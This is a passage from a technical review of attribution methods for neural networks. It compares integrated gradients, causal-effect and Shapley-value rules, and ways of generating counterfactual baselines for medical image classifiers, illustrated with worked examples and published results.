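The numerator is the causal effect that raising one feature in one particular input has on the network's output. IG averages these effects along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.

For the plant, the points on the line are (α, 3α). At each point, raising X1 by ε leaves the score unchanged and raising X2 by ε raises the score by ε, so IG attributes 0 × 1 = 0 to X1 and 1 × 3 = 3 to X2. This calculation doesn't use the garden's equation, X2 = 2·X1 + U. It describes real interventions on the model's inputs, but not interventions on the plant.

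IG also averages slopes taken mostly at inputs other than the one being explained, so it can differ from the direct effect. Take f = x1 · (2·x2 − 1), with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If x2 stays at 1, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But IG gives x1 no credit, because the slope for x1 at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is 2α − 1, which is negative on the first half of the path, positive on the second, and 0 on average. More generally, Raskutti and colleagues point out that IG always gives zero to a feature the model never uses along the path, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

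Atticus Geiger and colleagues describe a different limitation with a small network that adds four numbers. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one hidden neuron computes 3 + 4 = 7, another computes 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. IG gives each hidden neuron a score of 7. These scores are a fair measure of how much each neuron contributes, but they don't show that the neurons combine different inputs, so they only partly explain how the network arrives at 14. Any method that reduces a neuron's role to one number has the same problem.

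### Average causal effect

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, wanted an attribution that doesn't depend on the other features of the case at hand. They treat the network as an SCM in which the inputs cause the output, and define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting feature i to the value a as

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baselineᵢ

Here y is the network's output. The first term is the average of y when feature i is set to a and the other features vary as they do in the data. The baseline is a number rather than an input. It is the average of the first term over the feature's range, with all values equally likely unless the user has reason to choose another distribution. If changing the feature never changes the average output, its ACE is 0 for every value of a.

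They object to gradients partly because of the familiar saturation problem. They also object that a gradient is an individual causal effect, the result of a tiny change to one input vector, so the values of the other features can hide how much a feature matters in general. They think IG fixes the first problem but not the second.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the example f = a · b with the baseline (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), IG attributes about 3.5 to a and about 7.5 to b. For (3, 100), it attributes about 51 to a and about 245 to b. They call this misleading because the credit for a is nearly 15 times as large, even though only b differs between the two inputs.

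This criticism of IG is too harsh. Each attribution compares an input with (2, 2), not with the other input, and a differs from its baseline in both cases. Moving a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so a matters more in the second case. ACE would give a the same value for both inputs. If b averages 10 and a ranges from 0 to 4, that value is 3 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 10. This is a sensible summary of the effect of a = 3 across the data, but it doesn't describe either case well.

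ACE also does not satisfy completeness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues see no need for causal effects to add up to the difference between two outputs, which is reasonable for a measure of causal strength. However, this means ACE can't be used to divide up the gap between a patient's score and a healthy counterpart's.

Like IG, ACE as they compute it leaves out effects among the features. They assume that inputs may share a hidden common cause but do not cause one another, so fixing one input does not change the distribution of the others. Under that assumption, the ACE of fertiliser is 0. The definition of ACE would allow such effects, however. If height responded to fertiliser and fertiliser ranged from 0 to 1, the ACE of X1 = 1 would be 2 × 1 − 2 × ½ = 1.

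In one case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues let a change to one input affect later inputs. The network predicts a flight's path and feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so they rerun the sequence after each intervention. The causal links are known because they are part of the network.

One test used a network trained on long sequences whose class depended on the first three entries. IG gave credit to all three, and ACE only to the first two. Replacing the third entry with random noise changed none of the network's predictions in a million sequences, so ACE seems to have been right about the network, even though the task was designed to require that entry. This check is coarse, though, because replacing the second entry changed only nine predictions, and both methods gave it credit.

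### The dispute over dependent features

Whether an explanation should let features respond to each other has been argued over mostly in work on Shapley values. A Shapley value comes from revealing the features of a case one at a time, recording how far the expected output moves at each step, and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Something has to stand in for the features not yet revealed, which is the baseline problem again. If S is the set of revealed features, there are two common rules:

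marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal rule draws the remaining features from the data regardless of the revealed ones, while the conditional rule draws them from cases that match the revealed ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal rule on causal grounds. Its simplest example is a model f = x1 with two binary features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The average output is ½, and the output for (1, 1) is 1. Under the conditional rule, revealing x2 = 1 first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x1 must then also be 1. Revealing it second adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives x2 a credit of ¼, half of the total, although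 f does not depend on it. The marginal rule gives x1 the full ½ and x2 nothing.

They attribute this to people confusing a feature of the world with the number that goes into the program. If a clerk types the wrong height into the gardener's model, the fertiliser field stays as it was, however height and fertiliser are related in the garden. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, which is the marginal rule. The only causal knowledge required is that a program's inputs cause its output.

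Expected gradients (EG) with training images as baselines is also a marginal method, because it draws its baselines without regard to the input. In a linear model, the EG attribution equals the marginal Shapley value, which is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human movement. The marginal values came closer to the truth, which the paper defined as the coefficient times the distance from the average. That is a direct effect, so the experiments confirm that the marginal rule measures direct effects but can't show that people should want a direct effect.

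Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, think that the effect of changing only a model's inputs is often not the one to explain. They agree that one should intervene on features rather than just observe them, but they intervene in the world, where changing one feature can change others. Marginal Shapley values show only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker gets no credit if it works entirely through other features. In their example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Marginal values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter, whereas a person would probably say that the autumn day was unusually cool and the winter day unusually warm.

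Heskes and colleagues are still explaining the model's prediction. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe them as estimating contributions to the true outcome, but the formula Heskes and colleagues use averages f, the model's output. They aim to estimate a total effect on that output, so it would be a mistake to read their values as advice on how to increase bike rentals.

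Another common objection to the marginal rule is that it uses unrealistic inputs. It mixes features from different cases, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a heavily fertilised seedling. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, simulated data in which 20 features normally agree and, in outliers, five of them disagree with the rest. A standard detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five highest values. The marginal rule, whose mixing created artificial outliers of its own, was wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional rule was wrong far less often.

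Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for using the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5 percent of the data. The marginal value for sex dropped to zero, but the conditional values hardly changed.

The zero is correct as a direct effect, since editing the "sex" field would no longer change the output. But it doesn't show that the network is fair, because other fields presumably act as proxies for sex. The conditional values reflect these proxies, but they also reflect everything else correlated with the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The conditional rule still gave the index credit because it is correlated with features such as waist size.

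Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features under both rules and set the top ones to their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. To study the search for genes behind a drug response, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a sparse linear model, they found more of the 40 using the conditional ranking than the marginal one.

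Neither test quite settles the choice between the two rules. The loan test replaces inputs one by one, which is itself a direct intervention, so it favours the marginal rule almost by design. A real applicant who got a better-paid job might also change several other entries on the form, and would need to know the total effect. In the gene test, the conditional rule did better because it spreads credit over correlated genes, including those the sparse model had dropped. This helps to identify candidate genes for laboratory study, but doesn't show which of them are causes. Chen and colleagues also got similar results from marginal values by training a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values for the sparse model took six hours.

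Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the earlier paper with Janzing, look for a middle way. They intervene on the inputs as before but average only over results that lie on the data manifold:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X is realistic]

This prevents a dishonest developer from hiding a model's bias by changing its behaviour on impossible inputs. Taufiq and colleagues found it much less sensitive to correlation than the conditional rule, but correlation can still affect it. In Janzing's example, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting x2 to 1 and discarding the unrealistic results leaves only (1, 1), so x2 is again given an attribution of ¼.

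Janzing and colleagues are right that we should intervene directly on a model's inputs to find out which ones it uses, and that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Their critics correctly object that this approach leaves out much of what people mean by a cause, and that a model's behaviour on inputs that could never occur may be of little interest.

But conditioning on the data cannot replace a causal model. Suppose X1 is the length of a stake instead of fertiliser, and the gardener chooses the stake to suit the plant's height. The data could be the same as before, and the conditional rule would then give X1 the same credit. Yet a shorter stake would not make the plant shorter, so the total effect of X1 on the score would be 0 instead of 2. Heskes and colleagues make this point with four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features, and conditional Shapley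 values in their usual form are the same for all four.

For a method that starts from a baseline, choosing the effect largely means choosing the baseline. Comparing the fertilised plant with (0, 3) leaves a difference of 0 to explain, which is the direct effect of fertiliser. Comparing it with (0, 1), the same plant grown without fertiliser, leaves a difference of 2, which is the total effect. The usual baseline of (0, 0) leaves a difference of 3, which is neither the direct nor the total effect.

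## Generating a baseline that changes the classifier's decision

Working out how a diseased chest X-ray would look without the disease requires a model of how disease changes the image, just as working out how tall a fertilised plant would have grown without fertiliser requires knowing how fertiliser affects height. Few people have such a model for X-rays, so most researchers who generate baselines instead change the image until a classifier labels it healthy. The resulting baseline is called a decision counterfactual. Producing one requires a classifier and, usually, a collection of images to learn from, but no causal model.

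### Three requirements and a choice of target

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) and *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) set nearly the same requirements for a baseline. The classifier must put it in a different class from the image being explained, and it must look like real data and be close to that image. A black image usually fails all three requirements. A random training image from another class is realistic but not close to the image being explained. Adversarial examples meet the closeness requirement, but they don't look like real data.

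Alexander Geiger and colleagues also require realism and closeness in their definition of semantic missingness, but they want the prediction at the baseline to be neutral. This choice changes the total that integrated gradients (IG) divides among the input features. Suppose a two-class model gives a scan a 95 percent probability of disease, which is 2.9 in log-odds. A neutral baseline has log-odds of 0, and a baseline with a 99 percent predicted probability of being healthy has log-odds of −4.6. If IG explains the log-odds, it divides 2.9 with the neutral baseline and 7.5 with the healthy one. About 60 percent of the larger total comes from the distance between undecided and confidently healthy, so that total covers signs of health that the generator added as well as signs of disease that it removed.

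The two targets are easy to confuse because "a score near zero" can describe both. In a network with 1,000 classes, a goldfinch score near zero is almost neutral, since an even split would give each class 0.001. In a two-class network, a disease probability near zero is a confident prediction that the patient is well.

The healthy target is probably better for diagnosis, because doctors want to know why a scan looks ill rather than well. A search that stops at 50 percent may leave a scan with a half-erased tumour, which resembles neither a sick patient's scan nor a healthy one's. Despite their definition, Geiger and colleagues seem to have made the same choice in practice, because one of their two generators aims for 99 percent confidence in health.

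With more than two classes, someone also has to choose the alternative class. Shih and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples, oranges and bananas. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "apple and not orange" should point to colour. If the alternative were a banana, shape would matter too.

### Searching with gradients

The most direct method is to start from the image, compute how each pixel affects the healthy score, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat until the label changes. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn that this tends to produce adversarial examples. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. For example, a colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the score has an average slope of 0.05 for each, then changing every value by 0.002,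 or about half a grey level, in the direction that raises the score would increase it by about 15 (0.002 × 0.05 × 150,528), which is enough to reverse almost any decision.

IG from such a baseline still satisfies completeness. But the image and the baseline differ by faint speckle across the whole picture, so the attributions are speckled too. They may describe a real weakness of the network, but they don't help anyone see what distinguishes a sick lung from a healthy one. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this by searching along a low-dimensional manifold of image representations instead of changing pixels freely.

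Zhuo and Ge kept the search in pixel space but gave it a different goal. Their method, IG², takes a real image xʳ from another class as a reference, and looks for a change δ to the explained image x that minimises

‖f̃(x + δ) − f̃(xʳ)‖²

where f̃ is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. The altered image should therefore produce the same internal features as the reference. They call the final image GradCF and use it as the baseline. The images from the intermediate steps form the path along which IG² adds up gradients.

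They acknowledge that the search follows a standard adversarial attack, except that an attack keeps the total change too small to notice. They also say that GradCF stays close to real images of the other class, but their formula doesn't guarantee this, because very different pictures can produce similar features. One of their own results also raises doubts, because for maps of silicon wafer defects, the raw difference between the input and GradCF showed the defects but also a lot of noise in irrelevant places.

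Even so, GradCF was a useful baseline in the wafer experiment. With ordinary straight-line IG, agreement with the experts' annotations was 0.732 for a black baseline, 0.810 for real wafer maps and 0.845 for GradCF, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using the new path as well raised it only to 0.849. With the path from an older method, Guided IG, real wafer maps gave better agreement than GradCF.

In another of Zhuo and Ge's examples, the path matters more than the baseline. The function is f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) and the input is (3, 3). IG from (0, 0) gives x₂ no credit, while IG² from the GradCF baseline (0, 1) gives it some, which they consider more reasonable. But on the straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3), x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 everywhere after the starting point, so ordinary IG from the new baseline would still give x₁ all the credit, and the credit for x₂ comes from the bend in IG²'s path.

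The choice of reference class also affects the attribution map. A normal wafer is the obvious reference for a faulty one, but a Doberman has no obvious counterpart. Zhuo and Ge found that references from similar classes gave tighter maps, while those from unrelated classes gave more complete ones. In photographs that contained a distracting second object, agreement with the outlined object was 0.905 with similar classes and 0.864 with unrelated ones. For objects on a plain background, unrelated classes gave better agreement, at 0.781 compared with 0.755 for similar ones. By default, Zhuo and Ge average over references from many classes.

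### Training a generator around the classifier

Several years before IG², Shih and colleagues had dealt with realism by training a network to produce the baseline. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the fakes are convincing. Their method, GANMEX, looks for the baseline x′ that minimises

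‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S_c(x′)

where R is the probability that x′ is a real image and S_c is the explained classifier's probability for the target class c. The three terms correspond to closeness, realism and a changed decision.

Shih and colleagues adapted StarGAN, a system for turning images of one class into another. StarGAN normally trains its own network to check the class of each result. They replaced that network with the classifier they wanted to explain, kept its weights fixed, and added a penalty for results far from the original image. StarGAN already had a penalty for failing to restore an image after translating it to another class and back, but this still allowed a red digit to become green, as long as it turned red again on the way back. With the added penalty, the digits kept their colours.

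When the question was why a digit was a 0 and not a 6, the generator kept most of the curve, erased the top right corner and closed the lower loop. IG then highlighted the parts that had changed.

Shih and colleagues also tested GANMEX on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. Attribution should fall on whichever part, object or scene, differs between the two classes being compared. The score was the average attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. When the objects differed, GANMEX scored 0.459, compared with 0.711 for a black baseline and 0.610 for expected gradients (EG). When the scenes differed, GANMEX scored 1.027, compared with 2.440 for the black baseline and 1.074 for EG. GANMEX had the best score in both cases, but its score above 1 in the second means that the shared object received slightly more attribution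 per pixel than the scene.

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) is a GAN designed for medical scans. Its generator produces a scan from two lists of numbers, called latent codes. The first, z₁, describes the patient's anatomy, and the second, z₂, describes the disease. During training, z₂ is all zeros when the scan should be healthy and random otherwise, and the generator is penalised if a fixed classifier's output doesn't match the intended class. Each anatomy therefore has one healthy version and many diseased ones.

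To explain a real scan, Dravid and colleagues search for the two codes that best reproduce its pixels and the classifier's output. They then set z₂ to zero, which gives a healthy version with the same anatomy. They intend the classifier to call this version healthy with high confidence, so it is an opposite-class baseline. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes it as a counterfactual whose output is approximately 0. This is correct if the output is a probability, but a log-odds output of 0 would mean the classifier was undecided.

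Dravid and colleagues also changed the route from baseline to input. Blending the pixels of two scans can give an unrealistic mixture, so they gradually increase z₂ from zero and let the generator draw each stage. Their latent integrated gradients (LIG) averages the slopes at these stages and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

LIG = (G(z₁, z₂) − G(z₁, 0)) × ∫₀¹ ∂C(G(z₁, αz₂))/∂x dα

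where G is the generator and C is the classifier. The stages are more realistic, but the formula no longer guarantees completeness, because the route usually curves in pixel space. Take the earlier function f = x₁ · x₂ and a curved route (2α, 3α²) from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The slopes average 1 for both features, so this formula gives credits of 2 and 3, which add up to 5, although the output rises by 6.

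### Autoencoders and diffusion models

Geiger and colleagues returned to ordinary IG in pixel space and tried two newer kinds of generator. The first is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder that compresses a scan into a short latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into a scan. They train it only to reproduce scans. To make a baseline, they:

1. encode the patient's scan;
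2. decode the code and pass the result to the classifier;
3. adjust the code by gradient descent to raise the probability of health;
4. repeat until this probability reaches 99 percent, for at most 50 steps;
5. decode the final code.

The decoder has learned what scans look like, so changing its input code is less likely to produce speckle than freely changing about a quarter of a million pixels. Their formula includes a penalty for distance from the original, but they set its weight to zero and rely on starting close to the original and stopping early. Nothing then prevents the search from changing the patient's anatomy if that easily raises the healthy score.

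The second generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Geiger and colleagues give it the correct label for each training scan, and hide the label some of the time so that it also learns to work without one. To make a baseline, they add noise to the patient's scan and then remove it in 50 steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once without a label and once with the label "healthy". They combine the estimates as

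ε̂ = ε(no label) + s · [ε(healthy) − ε(no label)]

where ε is the estimated noise and s is 7 or 15, depending on the data. The bracket is the direction in which the "healthy" label pulls the image, and a large s exaggerates it. More initial noise gives the model more freedom to remove the disease, but also more opportunity to change the patient. They used much less noise for chest X-rays than for the other scans. Finally, they restore most of the original wherever the model made only a small change.

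The diffusion procedure does not use the explained classifier. The VAE is also trained without the classifier, but the classifier then guides the search through the VAE's latent code. Sobieski and Biecek had taken a similar approach in 2024 for black-box classifiers. They used a diffusion model with a compact latent code to generate many small variations of one source image, and recorded the classifier's score for each. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from the codes, and its gradient gave the direction in which to change the code. The same direction could change the classifier's decision on a whole collection of images, with only the distance adjusted for each.

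### Using the classifier to judge its own baseline

When the classifier being explained guides the search, it determines both the score to explain and what counts as healthy in the baseline. This is circular, and the medXGAN results show how far both can depart from real patients. One of the classifiers Dravid and colleagues explained correctly classified 75.0 percent of real chest X-rays and 93.7 percent of generated ones. They take this as a sign that the generator captured what the classifier had learned. If so, the generated images show disease as the classifier recognises it, including the classifier's mistakes.

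The circularity is not always a fault. In the earlier example, the model adds a shadow S and a hospital's printed marker M, and a patient's scan has both. A search for the lowest possible output removes both, giving the baseline (0, 0), and IG gives each feature a credit of 1. These credits are correct about the model and would show an engineer that it uses the marker. But the baseline doesn't show the patient in good health, because curing the disease would not remove the marker.

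A generator trained on correctly labeled data in which the marker is unrelated to disease would remove only the shadow and produce the baseline (0, 1), which shows this patient without the disease. However, the marker is the same in the input and the baseline, so it gets no attribution, and the map does not show that the model uses it.

Shih and colleagues argue that the classifier has to be part of the generator. They tested this by replacing the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should degrade any explanation of the classifier. GANMEX's baselines and attribution maps both degraded. Those from an otherwise similar GAN that had trained its own class checker changed little, so Shih and colleagues concluded that its explanations were not specific to the classifier.

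This conclusion seems too strong. A picture of the same patient in good health should not depend on which classifier is being explained, so an unchanged baseline is not a defect. The unchanged maps are more worrying, but IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and the outline of that difference can remain visible even when the gradients are random. The test shows that the baseline strongly affects how the map looks. Users of an independent generator should take this seriously, but it doesn't mean that the classifier must be used to generate the baseline.

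An independent generator has a different weakness because it learns from the same kind of data as the classifier. Suppose the marker appears on 90 percent of diseased scans and 10 percent of healthy ones, perhaps because one hospital treats the severe cases. A diffusion model guided towards "healthy" will then tend to erase the marker along with the shadow. A classifier is also most likely to rely on the marker when it is trained on data like these. Neither network can learn from the labels alone whether the disease produces the shadow or the marker.

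### Adding a learned prior to the search

The feature prior that Guo and Gong used in DeepPrior-EG could enter a search of this kind as a realism term. In the GANMEX formula, it would take the place of the discriminator:

x* = argmin over x′ of [ −log S_c(x′) + λ‖x − x′‖² − κ log P(F(x′)) ]

The first term favours the target class and the second favours closeness. In the third, F(x′) is the network's features for the candidate image, and P is their probability density in real images of the target class. λ and κ weight closeness and realism, respectively. The formula is an illustration, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

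With a multivariate Gaussian as the prior, the third term is κ times

½ (F − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F − μ) + constant

which is the squared distance from typical features, measured in standard deviations, and halved. Suppose two candidates are equally close to the original and equally healthy according to the classifier. If one lies 6 standard deviations from the average and the other lies 1, their penalties are 18 and 0.5 when κ is 1, so the search prefers the more typical image.

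Using the prior this way would solve two problems with DeepPrior-EG. The density of about 10⁻⁸¹⁷ would become a logarithm of about −1,880, which a computer can handle. The search would also follow the gradient of the penalty back through the network to find how to change the pixels to make the features more typical, instead of subtracting a probability from a pixel.

GradCF is close to a special case of this approach. If μ is the feature vector of a single reference image and all features vary equally and independently, the penalty becomes half the squared distance that Zhuo and Ge minimise. The noise in their raw differences therefore suggests that a prior on features may not be enough to keep an image realistic. The search could find odd pixel patterns that produce typical features, particularly if the prior uses features from the same classifier whose decision the search is meant to change.

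The closest published test put the prior on the inputs instead. *Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell and Seisenberger, 2023) combined counterfactuals with IG for patient records, and *QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2024) added a learned measure of realism. QUCE starts from a patient's record and follows the gradient of an objective that sums a target-class term, a distance term and the loss of a VAE trained on the data. The VAE loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a low value means the record is probable. QUCE also keeps the intermediate steps and integrates gradients along them.

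They tested QUCE on seven tabular datasets, five of them simulated cancer records. Its counterfactuals had a lower VAE loss than those of two older methods on every dataset. For simulated lung cancer patients held out of training, the losses were 0.93 for QUCE and 1.68 and 1.95 for the others. This shows that the added term worked, but it is weak evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic, because only QUCE minimised that loss. On a deletion test of the attributions, QUCE came first or tied for first on four of the seven datasets, with a lead of at most 0.011, so the prior made the counterfactuals more typical but did not clearly make the attributions more faithful.

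Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, use a simpler measure of realism, the distance to the nearest real records. They also let the user forbid impossible changes, such as a person getting younger. These rules add a little knowledge from outside the data and the classifier. But GradCFA's attributions are less informative than IG's. The method averages each feature's slope over the search and takes the absolute value, so the scores have no sign and don't add up to the change in output.

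### A test on three kinds of medical scan

Geiger and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of counterfactual baselines for IG. They first posted their results in 2025 and have since revised them. They trained separate classifiers on the oesophageal pressure recordings (manometry) mentioned earlier, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They then computed attributions for 80 diseased manometry recordings, 263 X-rays of collapsed lungs, which can leave a dark area, and 277 MRI scans of tumours, which mostly appear bright. Experts had outlined the diseased region in each of these recordings and scans.

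The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the outlined region, so lower is better.

| Baseline or method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training scans (EG) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training scans (EG) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
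| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Raw difference from the VAE counterfactual, without IG | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Counterfactual baselines gave the lowest share of attribution outside the region for all three types, although that share was still more than half. Consistent with the argument about missingness, the improvement over zeros was largest for manometry, where a baseline of zeros hides the symptom, and smallest for brain scans, where bright tumours stand out against black. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals per scan made little difference.

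On chest X-rays, simpler baselines came close. The blurred scan scored 0.87, slightly better than the VAE counterfactual. On another overlap measure, which accounts for how well the map ranks the pixels, an all-white baseline tied with the diffusion counterfactuals at 0.15 and beat the single VAE counterfactual, which scored 0.13. A white baseline is sensible when the symptom is dark, and it needs no training, whereas the diffusion model for these X-rays took over 40 hours to train.

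The healthy training scans are a control for whether any healthy scan would do as a baseline, and apparently it would not. Fifty real healthy scans were hardly better than fifty random training scans. A single healthy scan did slightly worse than the fifty, and the average of all the healthy scans did better by at most 0.01. On brain scans, all three healthy baselines were worse than a baseline of zeros. The counterfactuals' advantage therefore seems to come from resembling the particular patient.

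The raw difference between a scan and its counterfactual did much worse than IG from the same counterfactual. Generators make small changes all over an image, and IG gives little weight to those that hardly affect the classifier. The exception was manometry, where the raw difference from the VAE counterfactual did about as well on the ranking measure, with 0.33 against 0.32.

Geiger and colleagues also tested earlier methods. IG² put 0.88, 0.96 and 0.91 of its attribution outside the region, which is worse than the zero baseline on all three types of scan. The counterfactual IG designed for medical records scored 0.81, 0.90 and 0.72. LIG scored 0.80, 0.96 and 0.84, but this did not test medXGAN as originally described. Geiger and colleagues replaced the GAN with their VAE, and their formula blends the pixels of two decoded scans instead of moving through the latent code. This version of LIG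 differs from their own method mainly in replacing the patient's real scan with a reconstruction, so its poor scores may be due more to the reconstructions than to latent paths.

#### Are the counterfactuals realistic?

One of several realism checks in the paper's appendices measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real healthy scans in the classifier's feature space. On manometry, the distance from healthy scans was 1,038 for diseased scans and 443 for VAE counterfactuals, while two halves of the healthy set were 52 apart. The VAE therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap on manometry, compared with 78 percent on brain scans and only 7 percent on chest X-rays. The diffusion model closed about 45 percent on manometry, 35 percent on brain scans and 17 percent on chest X-rays. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their generators sometimes failed to produce realistic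 counterfactuals, especially for chest X-rays.

This check favours the VAE, because the same classifier guided the VAE's search and supplied the features for the comparison. It is also a poor guide to map quality. On brain scans, the VAE was much closer to the healthy scans by this measure, but the two generators scored almost the same for attribution.

A second check compares the average change per pixel inside and outside the diseased region. The change was greater inside in every case, with ratios from 1.70 for the VAE on chest X-rays to 5.37 for the diffusion model on brain scans. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the generators leave the surrounding anatomy largely intact, which is hard to reconcile with 97 percent of the total change to chest X-rays falling outside the diseased region. The ratio and the percentage can both be right if the region is small. With a ratio of 1.70, a region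 covering about 2 percent of the picture would contain about 3 percent of the change.

The best evidence comes from a test in which the exact counterfactual is known. Geiger and colleagues added an artificial tumour to healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to detect it, using the original scans as the exact counterfactuals. The attribution maps matched the tumour less and less well as they moved the baseline from the original scan towards the generated counterfactuals and then to a black image. Adding noise to the generated counterfactuals for real patients had a similar effect on all three types of scan. They also proved an upper limit on the attribution error that shrinks as the baseline approaches the true counterfactual.

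#### Why the revised paper sets ablation tests aside

All the scores so far measure overlap with expert-marked regions, which is evidence of plausibility. The 2025 version also relied on ablation tests, which replace the highest-ranked pixels and measure how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The revised version still reports these tests but no longer treats them as a measure of quality.

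Geiger and colleagues used a reference map to check whether ablation tests measured what they wanted. They took the map from the zero baseline and erased all attribution outside the diseased region, so that it contained no false attributions by their standard. If the tests worked as intended, this map should have done well. It did not do so consistently on any type of scan, and the results also depended on which values replaced the pixels. They give two possible explanations, which their experiment can't separate. Replacing pixels may create unnatural scans that disrupt the classifier wherever the pixels are, or the classifier may use information outside the marked region.

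Setting the tests aside is reasonable if the first explanation is right. But if the classifier does use information outside the region, a faithful map should show it, and a baseline that moves attribution into the region could make the explanation worse. The artificial tumours reduce this worry for one classifier, because the tumour was the only planned difference between the two classes. For the real scans, the experiment shows that counterfactual baselines move attribution toward the areas doctors consider important, but not whether the classifier used those areas.

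## Generating a baseline by intervening on a cause

A causal counterfactual requires a causal model, unlike a decision counterfactual. The gardener's plant has fertiliser X1 = 1 and height X2 = 3, and the model is X2 = 2·X1 + U. The three steps are easy to do by hand for this example.

1. Abduction: since 3 = 2·1 + U, the background factor U is 1.
2. Action: set X1 to 0 and keep U at 1.
3. Prediction: the height becomes 2·0 + 1 = 1.

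The counterfactual baseline is therefore (0, 1). The model's slope is 0 for X1 and 1 for X2, as before, so integrated gradients (IG) gives

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 0 = 0

IG₂ = (3 − 1) × 1 = 2

The total of 2 is exactly how much the fertiliser raised this plant's score. But all the credit goes to height, even though fertiliser is the only thing we set. A correct counterfactual makes the total a causal effect, but how it is split among the inputs still depends on which ones the model uses. Anyone who read the two attributions as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that the fertiliser had no effect on the score. Passing credit back from height to fertiliser requires further rules based on the causal graph.

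This misreading is less likely with images, because the cause, such as a disease, is usually not one of the input pixels. If the baseline shows the same patient without the disease, the attributions sum to the disease's effect on the score, and the map shows which pixels carried that effect.

Skipping abduction changes the answer. Suppose U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and take a taller plant, (1, 4), whose U is 2. Keeping its U gives the baseline (0, 2) and a fall of 2 in the score. Drawing a new U at random gives heights of 0, 1 or 2, which average 1, so the average fall is 3. The extra 1 comes from the plant's good seed or soil, so it is wrong to count it as an effect of fertiliser.

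### Learning the equations for images

Nobody can write down the equation for how a disease affects an X-ray, so researchers train networks to approximate it. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) replaces each equation of a structural causal model (SCM) with a learned component. The user supplies the causal graph, and the components learn how each variable depends on its direct causes, or parents. The paper tests this method on brain scans and on handwritten digits, where stroke thickness affects stroke brightness and both affect the image.

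Abduction is the hard part. The background factor of an image covers everything the graph leaves out, such as a person's handwriting or the folds of a patient's brain. Pawlowski and colleagues describe three ways to recover it:

- A normalising flow is a network that can run exactly backwards, so it recovers the factor exactly. It is expensive for large images because every step works at full size.
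- A variational autoencoder (VAE) recovers a short code, plus a remainder for whatever the decoder can't reproduce.
- A network trained like a GAN learns an approximate way back. They proposed this one without testing it.

With a VAE whose decoder assumes the same amount of pixel noise everywhere, the counterfactual image is

x̃ = x + [μ(z, new parents) − μ(z, old parents)]

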